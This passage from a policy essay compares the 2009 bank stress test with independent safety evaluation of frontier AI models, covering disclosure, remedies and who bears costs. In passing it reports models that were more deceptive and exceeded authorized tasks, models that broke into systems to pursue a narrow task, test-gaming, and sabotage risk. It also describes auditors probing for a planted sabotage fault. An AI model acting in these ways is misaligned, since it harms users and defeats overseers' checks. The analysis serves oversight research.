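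Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says a developer cannot publish everything because some information would help malicious people and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. The company's answer is to show the evidence to evaluators and let them publish their conclusions.

How well this works depends on how much evidence can be published. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It described the removals as protecting information that "could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state its main conclusions freely, disclose that Anthropic had removed material, and include a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see how much they must take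 on trust.

SCAP also kept the loan records secret and published only totals. An AI test can likewise be divided into parts to publish and parts to withhold. Reporting that a model broke into a difficult simulated network gives an attacker very little help, but a transcript of how it did so might provide a working method. For a biological test, even the list of tasks could be dangerous, because it may show which steps experts consider the hardest.

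Trade secrecy is less of an obstacle to publishing scores than to publishing the explanations behind them. Companies already advertise their models' scores at launch, so an official score for a released model would tell competitors little they could not find out by using it. Publishing scores for unreleased models is riskier, because a company that learns its rival has a much stronger model in training has a reason to hurry and may cut its own testing short. Keeping those scores secret does not reliably prevent this, since rumors can exaggerate a rival's lead.

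Publishing only an average would hide differences between companies. Suppose four companies' models succeed at 10, 12, 14 and 64 percent of a set of attacks. The average is 25 percent, the same as if all four had scored 25. The public would not learn that one model was far more dangerous than the rest, and the three safer companies would get no credit. An average also protects individual scores poorly when few companies take part. If there are only two, each can work out the other's score from the average and its own.

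Releasing results in stages looks more promising. One possible schedule would be:

| Stage | Who sees the results | What they see |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Government testers, the audit team, the company's board | Full results, methods and transcripts |
| At release | The public | Scores by company, test conditions, the remedy chosen, a note on what is missing |
| After repairs, or after a fixed period | The public | More of the tasks and evidence, except what would still help an attacker |

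Security researchers often disclose software faults in similar stages, telling the manufacturer first and the public once a repair exists. This is harder when nobody can repair the fault. Public disclosure might then never happen, and someone other than the company would need to make that decision.

Companies should also be able to correct mistakes before publication, as the banks did. Brundage and colleagues support this as long as it does not influence the conclusions. The disputes of May 2009 suggest publishing the preliminary score, the final score and the reason for any change as a precaution.

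### What would take the place of capital

A bank that failed SCAP had to raise common equity, a remedy with unusual advantages. Common equity absorbs losses of every kind, so the remedy was the same whether a bank might lose $5 billion more than expected on mortgages or on credit cards. Anyone could count the equity, and the bank could stay open while raising it.

AI has no all-purpose buffer like bank capital. A filter that blocks questions about biological viruses does nothing to stop a cyberattack, so the remedy has to fit the danger the test found.

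| Remedy | What it mainly reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Delaying the release | Misuse by customers | Use inside the company, theft of the model |
| Limiting access to chosen users | Misuse by strangers | Misuse by chosen users, use inside the company, theft |
| Adding safeguards | Misuse by ordinary customers | People who find a way around them |
| Retraining the model | Bad behavior that the tests found | Bad behavior that the tests missed |
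| Slowing down training | The speed at which new dangers arrive | Dangers from existing models |

In September 2026, Reuters reported (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*) that OpenAI had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorized tasks. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November. The episode shows that, in at least one case, a test result stopped the release of a valuable product. But OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and decided when a successor was good enough, so it was closer to a bank acting on its own stress test than to SCAP.

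Delaying a model's release also reduces risk less than it appears to. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the claim that, for some kinds of misalignment, catastrophic harm is less likely to come from outside customers than from use inside the company. If so, delaying release while staff keep using the model leaves most of that danger in place.

Safeguards are harder to measure than capital. Suppose a filter blocks 99 percent of harmful requests, and a determined person keeps rephrasing a blocked one. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 50 attempts succeeds is about 40 percent (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). An assessor would therefore need to retest the model with its safeguards on, using people who try hard to defeat them, before accepting that the company has fixed the problem.

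Several remedies may be needed at once. Anthropic attributed the break-ins it reported in July to both a failure of operational security and the models' own conduct, including a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Better isolation of the test computers would have prevented the break-ins but would not have improved the models' behavior. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes the company made in August. Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) notes that both OpenAI and Anthropic also reported slowing reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of training, to improve safety.

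SCAP set in advance how much capital a bank needed and by when. An AI counterpart would need a similar rule. For example, a model that completes a certain attack more than half the time with its safeguards off might be limited to approved users until a retest shows that the safeguards hold. Any such threshold would be partly arbitrary, as was SCAP's 4 percent target for common equity. Setting the threshold before testing makes it harder to change after a company's model has crossed it.

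### Who pays for a bad result

In 2009, shareholders of the weak banks gave up part of their ownership to new investors, and taxpayers backed the banks. When an AI company delays a model, its investors lose revenue and its customers wait for something useful. Some of those customers might have used the model to find and fix security flaws in their own software. If the company releases the model and it does serious damage, many of the people harmed will have had no part in the decision.

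The agencies tested all nineteen banks at once, so no bank had to admit weakness alone. AI companies release models at different times, which makes this problem worse. Suppose two companies have equally dangerous models, and each would earn an extra $300 million a month from releasing its own. If only the first company's model is tested in March and the company spends three months on safeguards, it gives up $900 million and may permanently lose some customers to the other. If both models are tested in March under the same rule, both companies wait and give up the revenue, so the more careful one does not bear the whole cost or lose ground to the other.

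The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for damage in some cases, which would shift more of the cost to the people who decide, but only up to what the company can pay. Brundage and colleagues propose that governments quickly settle whether insurers may exclude harm from AI, and require leading developers that sell to the government to carry explicit coverage. An insurer with money at stake would want to see test results, but it would have little loss history on which to base its prices.

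Judge argues in her study for Microsoft that the $700 billion rescue fund was critical to the rigor and credibility of the 2009 test (SCAP), because bank regulators hesitate to reveal bad news in public unless they have the tools to contain the consequences. In a 2025 speech published by the Federal Reserve, Barr agreed that the government backstop played a big role, and added that rigor and openness were doubly important with public money at stake.

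Judge's argument applies to AI even though there is no bank run to fear. An official who learns that a popular model can break into hospital networks has to consider the consequences of publishing that finding. If nobody has the power to restrict the model, nobody is ready to help the hospitals, and there is no plan for customers who depend on the model, the official has good reason to look for a milder interpretation of the result. A backstop for AI might therefore include legal authority to hold back a model, a paid team of security engineers with early access to it, and an agreed way to keep essential services running if the model has to be withdrawn.

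The analogy fails on the remedy, which mattered most in 2009. The weak banks lacked capital, and the Treasury could supply it within days, but no government can buy a safeguard that researchers do not yet know how to build. If a developer has let anyone download a model, nobody can recall the copies. Testing such a model is therefore useful as a safeguard only before release, and the available remedy is not to release it.

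### Restoring confidence or checking whether it is deserved

The officials who ran SCAP wanted to find out how much the banks would lose and to end the panic. These aims were more compatible than they might have been, because a bank is safer when its depositors trust it.

Trusting an AI model does not make it less dangerous, and unearned trust makes it more dangerous because customers will give it access to more of their systems and check its work less often. An assessment designed to reassure could therefore do harm in AI, even if the same design would have helped a bank.

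Public confidence still has some value. Brundage and colleagues hope that audits will allow hospitals, insurers and governments to adopt AI where it deserves their trust, and public alarm about a harmless model would also do harm. But the companies gain a lot when the public is reassured. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in autumn 2026, and a favorable audit would have helped the sale.

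Officials also have an interest in keeping people calm. At the meeting on 3 December, the task force and the companies repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies in cryptography "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". That may well be true, but SCAP's reassurances came with a loss estimate for each bank, which analysts could compare with their own estimates.

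Cotra thinks much of the talk of auditing is premature. An auditor verifies a claim against a standard, but AI companies do not yet make structured, standardized claims about risk, and there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. She favors making more of the evidence public so that researchers can debate it and work out the standards.

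Her objection is strongest for loss of control. Cyber tests already have clear tasks and outcomes, so a common exercise could start there, much as the agencies in 2009 had more usable information on credit cards than on mortgages. Even for misalignment, METR's reviews show that outsiders can test an argument before anyone has agreed on a standard. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report, on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and agreed that the risk was very low but found several of the supporting claims weak. It added that it would have been less sure if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that an assessor who must decide before release does not have.

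A developer could test auditors by training a model with a hidden fault, such as a habit of sabotaging one kind of code, and giving it to several audit teams along with some ordinary models. If most teams find the fault, their clean reports on other models deserve more weight, but if none does, a clean report means little.
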